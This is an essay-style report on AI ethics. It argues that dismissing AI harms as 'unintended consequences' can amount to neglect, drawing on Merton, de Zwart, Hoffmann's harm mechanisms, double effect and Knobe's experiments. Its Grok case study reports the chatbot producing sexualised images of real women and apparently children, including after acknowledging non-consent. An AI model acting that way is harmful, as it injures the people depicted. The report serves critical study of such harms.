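# Unintended consequences and neglect in the evaluation of AI projects

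## The argument and where it comes from

Teams that build AI systems usually judge them by a metric, a number that scores performance. They train a system on one set of records, test it on records it has not seen, and report the score. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right. If the score is high, the team counts the project a success. Some of these systems go on to hurt people, and their makers then often describe the harm as an unintended consequence. The phrase tends to work as an excuse, on the grounds that nobody is to blame for harm that nobody meant to happen. Some writers on AI ethics reject this excuse. They argue that dismissing possible harm as unintended is a form of neglect, and that anyone who evaluates an AI project should look for harm and give weight to the judgement of the people who would suffer it.

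*'AI for Social Good,' is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, by Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, describes governments that automate welfare eligibility checks, payments and fraud detection and present the result as good for everyone. But an automatic system can easily suspend a person's benefits and leave that person to fight the bureaucracy to get them back. The paper cites a man in India who starved to death after a technical fault with the identity card that entitled him to food. A team could test an identity system and find that it recognises 99 claimants in 100 without learning what happens to the one it fails to recognise.

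In this argument, harm means a setback to someone's interests, whether in health, income, liberty or standing. A stakeholder is anyone who builds a system, uses it or lives with its effects, including people who never chose to use it, so a claimant is as much a stakeholder as an engineer or a minister. Evaluation is the whole process of judging a project a success or a failure, both before and after release. A metric is therefore one input to an evaluation, and the argument is against teams that treat it as the whole evaluation.

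### A field without an agreed idea of "good"

The argument comes out of the field of AI for social good, which covers AI projects that their makers present as serving a public benefit, such as health, conservation or welfare. One large data-mining conference took "Data Mining for Social Good" as its theme in 2014, and by the late 2010s the field had summer fellowships and conference workshops. The collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) records this history and notes that data scientists had no thorough definition of "AI for social good". Projects under the label have conflicting political aims, and some are meant to make police operations more effective.

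Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet found that some existing definitions are merely aspirational, such as "human well-being on a large scale". Others point to unmet needs. A 2016 White House report, for example, referred to helping to solve the world's greatest challenges and inefficiencies. The Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, distinguished social from economic benefit and described work that would improve the lives of a broad population though it might bring no direct economic return. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet argue that these definitions tend to leave out how a project affects disadvantaged groups. Under most of them, a project would still qualify if it improved life for a broad population but made it worse for a small one.

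Other critics have objected that the term "AI for good" is vague. Moore (2019), in *AI for Not Bad*, argued that it gives people insufficient criteria for judging a project. Green (2019), in *"Good" isn't good enough*, compared the field to a "greedy algorithm", a procedure that takes whichever next step looks best without considering where the steps lead. In this field, the next step is always a technical reform. More recently, Hardcastle, Raman and colleagues, in *Rethinking AI for Good*, warned that the phrase could become an "empty signifier", a label that fits any content, and that developers cannot establish the good of a project just by associating it with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Nobody can show that a project failed to do good if its intended good was never specified, so evaluators use a test score instead.

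Elizabeth Bondi, Lily Xu and Jackson Killian, of Harvard's engineering school, and Diana Acosta-Navas, of its philosophy department, presented *Envisioning Communities* (2021) at a conference on AI, ethics and society. They started from the claim that researchers had seldom proposed definitions of social good and had never agreed on one. Those who did address the question often took a utilitarian view, ranking outcomes by total benefit, which favours the needs of the majority over those of people society has historically pushed aside.

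Bondi and colleagues' remedy was to let the affected community say what counts as good. Their framework, PACT (a Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies), combines two older ideas. It judges a project by whether it widens people's real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value, a standard taken from the capabilities approach in philosophy and economics. Its working method comes from participatory design, in which community members join as partners throughout the project and help judge the result. Bondi and colleagues also provided a list of guiding questions for research teams, which they called incomplete.

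PACT deliberately gives no general definition of "good". In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, by contrast, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noted that definitions still varied and stipulated their own, under which a project belongs to the field only if its makers design it with the communities it affects and put equity first. This is tidy, but it makes participation part of the term's meaning. A team that sees no need for participation can use another term, and would still need a reason to change its mind.

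### From one sentence to five premises

The charge of neglect could supply that reason, but Bondi and colleagues spend only one sentence on it. Late in the paper, they say that dismissing possible harms as unintended consequences is neglect, and cite Parvin and Pollock's essay *Unintended by Design* (2020) for support. In the same section, they warn against relying on accuracy, precision (the share of a system's positive calls that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it catches).

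The citation supports part of the argument. Parvin and Pollock argue that technologists use "unintended" for harms they could anticipate but regard as somebody else's business, and that people whose actions have "knowable potential to harm" should answer for them. But their complaint is about accountability, and they do not use the word "neglect" in the body of the essay. Near the end, they remark that innocence and blame are not necessarily at stake. Neglect is a more serious charge because it requires a prior duty. Neither work explains where that duty comes from or how far it goes, so what follows is a reconstruction of the full argument in its most defensible form.

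1. Many of the harms that developers call unintended were foreseen or foreseeable.
2. Whoever starts a project that can hurt others has a duty to look for such harm.
3. To dismiss the harm without looking for it, or without acting on what one finds, breaches that duty.
4. Standard metrics do not do the looking.
5. Affected people, above all the most vulnerable, know of harms that designers miss, and they have a claim to be heard.

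The argument's conclusion is that evaluators of an AI project should look for harm and give weight to the judgement of the people the project affects, above all the most vulnerable.

In this report, an unintended consequence is an outcome the actor does not aim at, even if the actor foresaw it. It is foreseeable if reasonable inquiry would have revealed it beforehand, even if no one inquired. Neglect is failing to look for, or act on, harm that one had a duty to consider. The most vulnerable stakeholders are those whom a failure would probably hurt most and who are least able to avoid it or obtain redress.

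Premises 1 and 4 are empirical. Testing premise 1 requires finding out what developers knew, or could have learned, before particular systems did damage. It also requires a moral judgement, because "reasonable inquiry" depends on how much effort one may fairly expect. *Joint Workshop on AI for Social Good*, the announcement by Fang, Aylett-Bullock and colleagues of a 2019 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, offers a small piece of evidence. It lists among the field's main challenges that deployed systems "often produce unintended negative consequences". If such consequences are frequent, and researchers say so in public, a later team can hardly claim that harm of some kind was unimaginable, though it may still have had no way of predicting the particular harm that occurred. Using the phrase is not in itself neglect, since the organisers raised the problem in order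 to work on it. The charge applies to people who use the phrase to close the matter.

Premises 2 and 3 are moral claims. Premise 3 follows almost directly from premise 2, because if there is a duty to look for harm, declining to look breaches it. Most of the moral dispute is therefore about premise 2. Nearly any project can hurt someone, and a duty to look for every possible harm would never end. A defender of the argument has to say how much looking is enough, and why the duty falls on the developer when a client or regulator might also take it on.

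Premise 5 combines an empirical claim about what people know with a moral claim about what others owe them, and either could be true without the other. A flood forecaster might learn a lot from villagers about where warnings fail to arrive without owing them a say over the forecasting model. People may also be entitled to a say in decisions about their own lives even if the designers already know everything they would report.

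Majumdar and colleagues, who interviewed 26 researchers in the field in 2025, report an anecdote relevant to the empirical half of the argument. One researcher recalled a trip to discuss AI for wildlife conservation. A senior official was delighted with the idea, but the rangers said that they did not need AI. They said they needed better shoes and better guns, because the poachers had better guns than they did. A team that spoke only to the official would have missed this. The story is one researcher's recollection, though, and it concerns the rangers' knowledge of a need. Premise 5 requires that affected people also know about harms, which requires separate evidence.

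The conclusion has two parts, and a reader can accept one without the other. Someone who doubts premise 5 may still agree that developers should search for harm, but leave the search to engineers and auditors. Someone who doubts premise 2 may still want affected people to have a voice on democratic grounds, without accusing anyone of neglect. How often the charge of neglect applies depends on premise 1. A developer who did not foresee a harm has not been neglectful if reasonable inquiry would not have revealed it, although ignoring the first reports of injury after release could still be neglect.

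### The field in 2026

AI for social good has grown a great deal since Bondi and colleagues wrote. According to a 2024 McKinsey report cited by Majumdar and colleagues, the number of projects rose from 170 in 2018 to more than 600 in 2023, and 72% never left research and development. The United Nations promotes the idea across its agencies. In August, allAfrica (2026) carried an article from the UN's news service that described faster tuberculosis screening for gold miners in Ethiopia and quicker detection of methane leaks. Funders now talk about AI for social good more cautiously. The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) acknowledges that AI could close long-standing gaps in health and well-being or widen them.

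The dispute over who defines "good" reached the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in July 2025. The organisers asked their keynote speaker, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, to remove slides hours before the talk, according to *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025). The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that runs the summit, replied that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views. It did not deny demanding the cuts, according to an editor's note to Birhane's own account. In an interview for the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Birhane later criticised the "AI for good" framing for treating complex political and social questions as technical ones. The summit kept its name when the agency's head opened it again in July 2026 (Bogdan-Martin, 2026, *Together for AI for Good*).

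The newest part of the field works with AI agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps, whereas older systems mostly classified or predicted. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) surveyed 112 papers on such agents, most from 2023 or later. Two language models labelled each paper from its title and abstract, and one of the researchers labelled 50 by hand as a check.

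| What the 112 papers report | Papers |
|---|---|
| No geographic setting | 82 (73%) |
| Any deployment or small-scale test | 28 (25%) |
| Deployment in the field | 5 (4.5%) |
| Evaluation mainly by conceptual study, simulation or offline benchmark | 78 (70%) |
| Evaluation mainly by user study or field study | 16 (14%) |

These papers most often invoke the goal of peace, justice and strong institutions. Only 5 of the 39 papers that invoke it mention any geography, even one as broad as "global". Yet whether an agent for public administration does good or harm depends heavily on the laws and offices of the place where it is used.

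These figures bear on premises 4 and 5. A simulation or an offline benchmark can show that agents coordinate well or complete their tasks, but neither involves people whom the system might hurt. And a team that has not settled where its system will run cannot ask the people there what worries them. The figures call for some caution because abstracts are short, and a paper may name a place or describe a consultation in its main text. The human coder's classifications of which systems had been deployed also matched the language models' only moderately. Nemkova and colleagues found little systematic discussion of failures or of harms discovered in testing, but few authors would put such a discussion in an abstract.

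The survey also limits how widely the charge of neglect can apply. Most of these projects exist only in simulation, so there is no harm yet for anyone to excuse. But the researchers already claim a social benefit, and their designs are easiest to change at this stage. Nemkova and colleagues, citing Bondi and colleagues among others, recommend that affected people help define the problem and the criteria for success before designers fix the architecture, and help decide whether the system should exist at all. They also want every paper to name the community its system is meant to serve and report how the system could fail.

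## Unintended, unanticipated and unforeseeable harm

According to premise 1, developers foresaw, or could have foreseen, many of the harms that they call unintended. Calling a harm unintended means only that nobody wanted it, and it may still have been foreseeable. Suppose a landlord skips the yearly boiler inspection and fumes from the boiler poison a tenant. The landlord did not intend the harm and may not have anticipated it, but it was foreseeable, because an engineer would have found the leak in half an hour.

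### Merton's five factors

The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* gives five reasons why purposeful action so often has results that the actor did not expect. One is ignorance. Some situations are too complicated for anyone to predict how they will turn out, and people often have to act before they know enough, since finding out takes time and effort. Another is error. People misjudge a situation, choose the wrong course or carry it out badly, and they commonly assume that what worked last time will work again. Merton's category of error also includes attending to only some of the relevant facts, ranging from "simple neglect", a lack of thoroughness in examining the situation, to a pathological refusal to consider certain facts at all.

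Merton called the third factor the "imperious immediacy of interest". A person wants the immediate result of an action so badly that they give no thought to its other results. Basic values can have a similar effect, because someone who feels bound to act in a certain way may not ask what will follow. In Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, Puritans worked hard and lived frugally because their faith required it, and the wealth they built up gradually weakened that faith. The last factor is public prediction, which can change the behaviour it describes and so prove false. Marx predicted that the mass of workers would sink further into misery. Merton suggested that socialist preaching had encouraged workers to organise, and that their bargaining slowed the process.

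Merton was explaining mistakes, not assigning blame, but his list shows why "we did not anticipate it" is not always a good excuse. His word "unanticipated" covers people who could not have known, and they have a good excuse. It also covers people who never examined the situation properly, or who were too keen on the immediate result to think about anything else, and their excuse is much weaker.

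### How "unintended" took over

The term "unanticipated consequences" has since largely given way to "unintended consequences". Frank de Zwart, a policy scholar, traced this change in a 2015 article that Parvin and Pollock draw on. In Google's collection of scanned books, "unintended consequences" became the more common term in the early 1960s. When de Zwart searched Google Scholar, he found about 110,000 results for it and 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences".

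De Zwart holds Merton partly responsible for the confusion between "unintended" and "unanticipated". Merton used the words interchangeably in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, a later and very influential book. By then he had taken up functionalism, a school that explained social customs by what they do for a society, and he wanted to contrast people's purposes with effects they neither intend nor recognise. The Hopi rain dance, for instance, does not bring rain, but it may hold the group together. Because the contrast was about intention, "unintended" was the natural word, and it stayed in use after functionalism declined. De Zwart thinks it also caught on because it sounds close to "unwanted", and because it suits both analysts, who look clever when they uncover what policymakers supposedly missed, and policymakers, who would rather seem surprised than defend a choice that hurt people.

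De Zwart separated the two ideas again in a small table.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | Outcomes the actor set out to bring about | Outcomes the actor foresaw, did not aim at, and allowed |
| **Unanticipated** | (empty) | Outcomes that took the actor by surprise |

The cell for intended but unanticipated outcomes is empty because nobody can aim at an outcome without having it in mind. A gambler who bets on a long shot still has the win in mind, so a hoped-for but improbable result counts as anticipated. De Zwart focuses on outcomes that are anticipated but unintended, which he calls "permitted outcomes". He argues that readers who take "unintended" to mean "unanticipated" overlook these outcomes and the decisions behind them.

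### Harms that somebody foresaw and allowed

De Zwart's simplest example is the side effects of medicine. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows that it may cause nausea and does not want that, but judges that the cure is worth it. The nausea is a permitted outcome. Permitting such an outcome is usually defensible, so putting a harm in this category does not by itself mean that anyone is to blame.

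His more troubling example is China's one-child policy. Official statistics for 2010 showed 118 boys born for every 100 girls, and researchers often describe the missing girls as an unintended consequence of the policy. Many families wanted a son and, because the state allowed them only one child, used sex selection to make sure of a boy. De Zwart concedes that households could hardly have foreseen the national total, but a government imposed the policy, and forecasting is part of a government's job. He cites the historical work of Susan Greenhalgh, who found that the policy's makers did anticipate the shortage of girls. Party propagandists knew that rural couples might abandon or even kill infant daughters. The authorities told rural officials to teach that girls were worth as much as boys, and forbade scholars to study the sex ratio.

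The doctor weighs a harm and a benefit to the same person, and can tell the patient about both. The Chinese authorities accepted a harm to girls for the sake of slower population growth, and then kept the public from discussing it. De Zwart's category does not distinguish these cases morally, but it does change the investigator's question from why the authorities failed to foresee the harm to why they went ahead despite it. De Zwart suggests several possible reasons. They may have thought that doing nothing would be worse, or not cared, or gambled that the damage would be small. They may also have weighed the matter on moral grounds, as the doctrine of double effect, a traditional rule about causing foreseen but unintended harm, requires.

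### Surprises that inquiry would have prevented

De Zwart's table puts all unanticipated consequences in one cell, so it groups the landlord with the leaking boiler and people whom no inspection could have helped. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s because these gases don't burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer. No reasonable inquiry in the 1930s would have revealed that, but a company that kept selling the gases after 1974 could have foreseen the harm.

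The lack of this division causes a problem in one of de Zwart's own examples. Organisations that manage staff by numerical targets often find that people fixate on the measure and lose sight of the work. Because the management literature documents this thoroughly, de Zwart thinks managers are more likely to have foreseen and accepted the effect than to have been surprised by it. But the literature shows only that a manager could have known. A manager who never read it has failed to inquire, which is a different fault from knowing and carrying on. De Zwart does grant that one would have to check each case.

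A harm can also become foreseeable after release. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Many of them lost hours of care although their health had not changed, and they complained. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Perhaps nobody could fairly have expected them to catch it before launch, but they had every reason to look for it once people complained.

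Foreseeability also depends on how the harm is described. "Somebody will misuse this" is true of nearly every product and too vague for a designer to act on. At the other extreme, nobody can predict which user will hurt which victim on which day. A fair test between these extremes is whether the developer could have known what kind of harm to expect, who would suffer it and how it would come about, in enough detail to do something about it. A warning that a tool will let strangers undress women in photographs meets that test, even without a date or a number.

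### The angel trick

Designers sometimes hear a warning about harm and do not act on it. Parvin and Pollock's essay centers on such a conversation, which they composed from several real encounters. A man who is enthusiastic about smart cities praises a central control room that could clear traffic ahead of ambulances. A feminist scholar replies that the system would make mass surveillance possible, and that a hack or breakdown could spread through the whole city, whereas the failure of an existing system stays local. She adds that somebody has to mine the minerals for the sensors and later dispose of them, and that a patient who gets to hospital sooner may still wait for hours there. "Sure," he says. "There are always unintended consequences." When she presses him, he answers that such things are for policymakers, that hospitals have a separate budget, and that the city must not fall behind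 its rivals.

He must mean that these problems are somebody else's business, not that nobody could anticipate them, since she has just listed them. Parvin and Pollock object to this use of "unintended". They call it the "angel trick", after feminist theorist Donna Haraway's "god trick", in which people who claim to be objective pretend to see everything from nowhere in particular. An angel only carries out orders within a small domain and claims to be powerless everywhere else. This looks like modesty, so it is hard to challenge. Parvin and Pollock add that technologists seem quite ready to take credit for unplanned results that turn out well.

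A composite conversation can show how an evasion works but not how often people use it. Not every narrow remit is an evasion. A traffic engineer cannot hire more doctors, and the queue at the hospital would exist without the control room. The queue is more a reason to doubt the project's benefit than a harm the project does. Parvin and Pollock reply that ignoring the waiting room is itself a deliberate decision. That seems right about the city, which runs or regulates both services, but less clearly right about the engineer. The control room would, however, create the surveillance, and its designers would decide what the cameras record. If they say that privacy is somebody else's job, it is fair to ask whose job it is and whether that person knows. In the conversation, the man admits that policymakers have yet to give any clear direction, so nobody better qualified has taken up the concern.

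### Grok and the undressed photographs

In the last days of December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X flooded its chatbot, Grok, with requests to undress people. Some had made such requests for months. Grok, made by Musk's AI company xAI, answers requests publicly from an account on X. A user could point it to a photograph of a woman, type a few words, and get back a picture of her in a tiny bikini. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, at least 41% of those it reviewed, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate just over three million sexualised images, including those of men and children. It estimated that about 23,000 images produced over 11 days appeared to show children.

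One of the women was the writer Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with Musk. She told Fortune (2026) that Grok had acknowledged that she did not consent and had then produced even more explicit images. Musk placed responsibility for the harm on users, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also said that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes do "something unexpected", and that the company fixed such bugs at once. His claim that such behaviour was unexpected can be checked against the record.

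On 4 August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. A journalist at The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first attempt, without asking for nudity. Ten days after the release, 15 organisations signed the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). At that time, the spicy mode did not work on uploaded photographs of real people. The signatories pointed out that xAI could lift this limit at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

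The signatories expected a change to the spicy mode of a separate app, but the change in December was photo editing inside X, where Grok posted the results in a public feed. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, explained that the app had at least made it harder to use real photographs. Still, the signatories had named the kind of harm, the people it would hurt and the safeguard whose removal would cause it. They were much less specific about children, and worried more about young users of the app than about children in the pictures. They also wrote to American prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission, not to xAI. The letter therefore proves that outsiders could foresee the harm to adults, but not that anyone at the company did.

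In January, some of the signatories said that events had proved them right. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the AI watchdog The Midas Project, who said they had warned of "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". A lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation called the harm "entirely predictable and avoidable". Such remarks are weak evidence of foreseeability on their own, because almost anything looks predictable afterwards, but the letter is stronger evidence because it was dated August.

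The evidence about what managers knew comes mainly from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Two people told the reporters that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. X's filters caught child abuse material mostly by matching it against a database of known images, so new images would not automatically trigger them. Safety staff at X struggled to find out which xAI team to approach, and xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of the year.

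These sources are anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. Musk and xAI did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. But the public record includes a June 2025 post on X about how Grok would undress or edit pictures of real women, which drew more than 27 million views. Someone in charge of Grok very likely heard of it.

European law obliges very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) summarises a forthcoming study of X's three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If she is right, X looked for harm but wrongly left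 its own chatbot out of the search.

Regulators have not yet ruled on this. The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had assessed Grok's risks before deploying it. Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided in December 2026. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom began deciding in October whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

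The harm was plainly foreseeable. The June post and the August letter show that anyone at xAI who had looked into the matter before December would have learned what to expect. If the Post's sources are telling the truth, managers did not need to look, because their own staff had told them. In that case the images of women were a permitted outcome in de Zwart's sense. So were the images of children, although the evidence of warnings about those rests on two anonymous people. Even without warnings, that risk was easy to see, because a tool that will undress anyone in a photograph will undress a child unless somebody prevents it.

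The harm might even have been intended. Winters blames "foreseeable and purposeful choices", but a company can choose a design on purpose without wanting all its effects. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk was pressing staff to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok, and that average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first weeks of January than in the same period of December. If somebody at xAI had wanted the undressed pictures because they would attract users, the pictures would have been intended as a means to that end. Musk appeared to encourage the trend once it had started, but the published evidence does not show that anyone planned it beforehand. A milder explanation, Merton's immediacy of interest, is that managers may have cared so much about usage that they never seriously considered the warnings.

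On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Post found that American users could still make such images in the separate Grok app. The News International cited Reuters findings that Grok continued to sexualise people even when users said those people had not consented. xAI could not call these later images unexpected, whatever it knew in December.

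### Why intent still matters for prevention

A critic could object that "unintended" is a useful word because people who want to prevent harm need to know about intent. Hoffmann's work offers good support for this objection. She studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and derived six mechanisms of harm, each of which calls for its own remedy. She then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200.

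| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Remedies Hoffmann discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | A developer builds a system to do harm | Bans, or strict oversight where society accepts the harm, as in war |
| Misuse (intentional) | A user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's intentions | Limits on outputs and access; testing by people who try to misuse the system |
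| Attack (intentional) | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Back-up checks, so that no important output depends on a single input |
| AI failure (unintentional) | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | Testing standards; complaints procedures with human review |
| Failure of oversight (unintentional) | A human supervisor does not catch or overrule a bad output | Designs that allow for human attention spans and reaction times |
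| Integration harm (unintentional) | The system works as planned in a setting that does not suit it | Impact assessments that consult the people affected |

Starbucks used an algorithm to match shifts to the expected number of customers, which left its workers with unstable hours and schedules that changed at short notice. Hoffmann classifies this as integration harm because the company probably did not intend to cause hardship. A ban on malicious software would not have helped these workers.

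Intent helps a regulator identify whose behaviour has to change, but the regulator also needs to know what Starbucks foresaw to decide whether information will be enough to change it. If nobody there had thought about the workers' need for a steady income, an impact assessment would have revealed it. If managers had thought about it and preferred the savings, they would have learned nothing new from an assessment, and only a rule or a penalty would have made a difference. If the harm had been unforeseeable, the best protection would have been to monitor the system closely after release and compensate anyone it hurt.

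Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a matter of degree. She writes that many incidents result from negligence or from "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm", and that outsiders can seldom see how a company reached its decisions. She therefore treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a sensible way to sort incidents, but it means we cannot tell from her totals how many developers were innocent. AI failures figure in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, and some of those developers may have known about the fault and released the system anyway. Nor can we use her totals to confirm premise 1, since she did not set out to count how many harms were foreseeable. The Grok case shows that a company can claim surprise at a harm that others had described in advance, but not that this happens often enough to justify the word "many" in the premise.

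Grok also fits awkwardly into Hoffmann's scheme, which places "nudify" apps under harm by design and defines misuse as use against the developer's intentions. Grok's makers built a general-purpose product, but users wanted nudified pictures and managers had apparently heard what would happen. A category for permitted harm would fit the case better than either harm by design or misuse.

### Warnings as a weapon against reform

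The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to distrust people who predict bad consequences. His book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) examines two centuries of conservative arguments against reform, including what he called the perversity thesis, which holds that any attempt to improve society will worsen the condition it is meant to cure. Opponents of England's Poor Laws argued that relief encouraged poverty, and opponents of the minimum wage argue that it puts low-paid workers out of work. Hirschman accepted that such reversals occur but doubted that they are as common as people claim. Governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. An opponent of AI could make the same kind of argument. Anyone can imagine how a tuberculosis screening tool might backfire, and if every imagined harm were a reason to stop, nobody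 would build the tool and some patients would die undiagnosed.

Premise 1 does not commit anyone to that. A harm was foreseeable if inquiry would have produced evidence of it, and some warnings have much more evidence behind them than others. The organisations that wrote in August 2025 identified one product and one safeguard, and could point to what a journalist had already got the product to do. People who use the perversity thesis, by contrast, apply it to a reform as a general law before anyone has looked at the details. Foreseeing a harm also does not always oblige anyone to give up the project. The doctor still prescribes the drug, and the scholar in the coffee shop wants the designers to deal with the problems during design.

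Hirschman's point partly counts against Parvin and Pollock's essay. Their scholar lists her worries without estimating how likely or serious they are, and the essay gives no way to weigh them against the lives that faster ambulances might save. If a city had to resolve every such worry before changing a traffic light, it would be failing people too.

His confidence in correction, however, depends on officials watching for bad effects and acting on them. De Zwart remarks that officials may detect or even anticipate a perverse effect and do nothing about it. In Arkansas, the people who had lost care hours reported the problem, but the state kept using the faulty calculation until they sued.

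## When failing to foresee harm is neglect

According to premises 2 and 3, anyone who starts a project that can hurt others has a duty to look for the harm, and breaches that duty by dismissing the harm. People who offer "we did not intend it" as a full excuse have to reject at least one of these premises. In their view, only the developers' intentions matter morally, so developers who were trying to do good are not to blame.

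### The case for intention

The doctrine of double effect is the most careful version of the idea that intention matters. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that they do not intend the death. Alison McIntyre sets out the later versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. In these versions, an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

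1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The standard illustration compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. Many people think the terror bomber acts wrongly and the tactical bomber does not, even if both are certain to kill the same number.

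Developers might hope to be in the tactical bomber's position. Suppose a company sells a government agency a system that detects benefit fraud but also stops payments to some honest claimants. The company wanted to catch fraud, and doing so does not require honest people to lose their money, so it meets the first three conditions. But to know whether it meets the fourth, the company must have some idea of how many honest people will lose their payments and what will happen to them.

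McIntyre warns against thinking a harm is permissible merely because the agent foresaw it without intending it. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stone pain could not defend the decision by saying they only wanted to relieve the pain. She suggests a further condition, that agents try to minimise the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that agents must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to minimise harm. The tactical bomber may therefore have to fly a more dangerous route, and the laws of war may require him to warn the town.

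A company that relies on double effect therefore has to look for harm, because it cannot weigh or minimise harm it has not found. The four conditions do not cover harm that nobody foresaw, but a rule that let a company avoid them by deliberately not investigating would be strange.

McIntyre also doubts that the doctrine explains our judgements. One difficulty is that some harms are so close to the agent's means that calling them side effects seems artificial. If the company sets its system to suspend everyone with irregular earnings, knowing that most of them are honest, it can't plausibly say that it intended to suspend only the suspicious ones. Critics also complain that the fourth condition is vague, and that people who apply it are really relying on more specific principles. And some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think that a bad intention shows what was wrong with someone's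 reasoning but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. If they are right, good intentions are even less useful as an excuse.

### The chairman who did not care

Ordinary people do not seem to accept the excuse either, at least from someone who knew about the harm. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories about a company chairman, assigned at random. In one, a vice-president proposes a programme that will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as he can make. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. In the other, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent.

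Of the people who read the harmful version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the other version said he helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people, in which a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill moves soldiers into the line of fire or out of it. This time 77% called the harm intentional and 30% called the help intentional. Across the two experiments, people gave the indifferent man an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when he did harm, but only 1.4 for praise when he did good. Researchers have since replicated the pattern with other cases, in other cultures and among children, according to the review *The Knobe Effect*.

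The result is awkward for a company that claims credit for unplanned benefits but disowns unplanned damage, because most people did the reverse. But it does not prove that foreseen harm is intentional. In a later paper, Knobe replied to the philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, who accepted his findings about how people talk but suspected that people call an act intentional to convey blame. If they are right, his subjects were condemning the chairman more than describing his state of mind. Investigators should therefore be wary of their impression that a company must have wanted a harm that disgusts them.

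The experiment also leaves out the hardest case for premise 3, in which nobody warned the developer about the harm and the developer would have cared. Many developers can truthfully say they were in that position, whereas the chairman was warned and said he did not care.

### Four grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, has four grades of fault that are useful for separating these cases. The examples in the table apply them to the fraud-detection system.

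| Grade | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the harm, as an end or a means | The company wants honest claimants to give up, because the agency pays it for every case closed |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that the harm will follow | Tests show that the system will suspend hundreds of honest people a month |
| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk, and goes ahead | An engineer warns that the system misreads irregular earnings, and managers launch it without checking |
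| Negligence | Is unaware of such a risk but ought to be aware of it | Nobody asks how the system treats irregular earnings |

A developer who says "We did not intend it" denies only that the harm was their purpose. Someone who knew about the harm, recklessly risked it, or never thought about it could say this, as could someone entirely innocent. The outcomes that de Zwart calls permitted fall under knowledge and recklessness. To answer the charge of neglect, a developer also has to show either that reasonable inquiry would not have revealed the harm or that the precaution would have been too burdensome.

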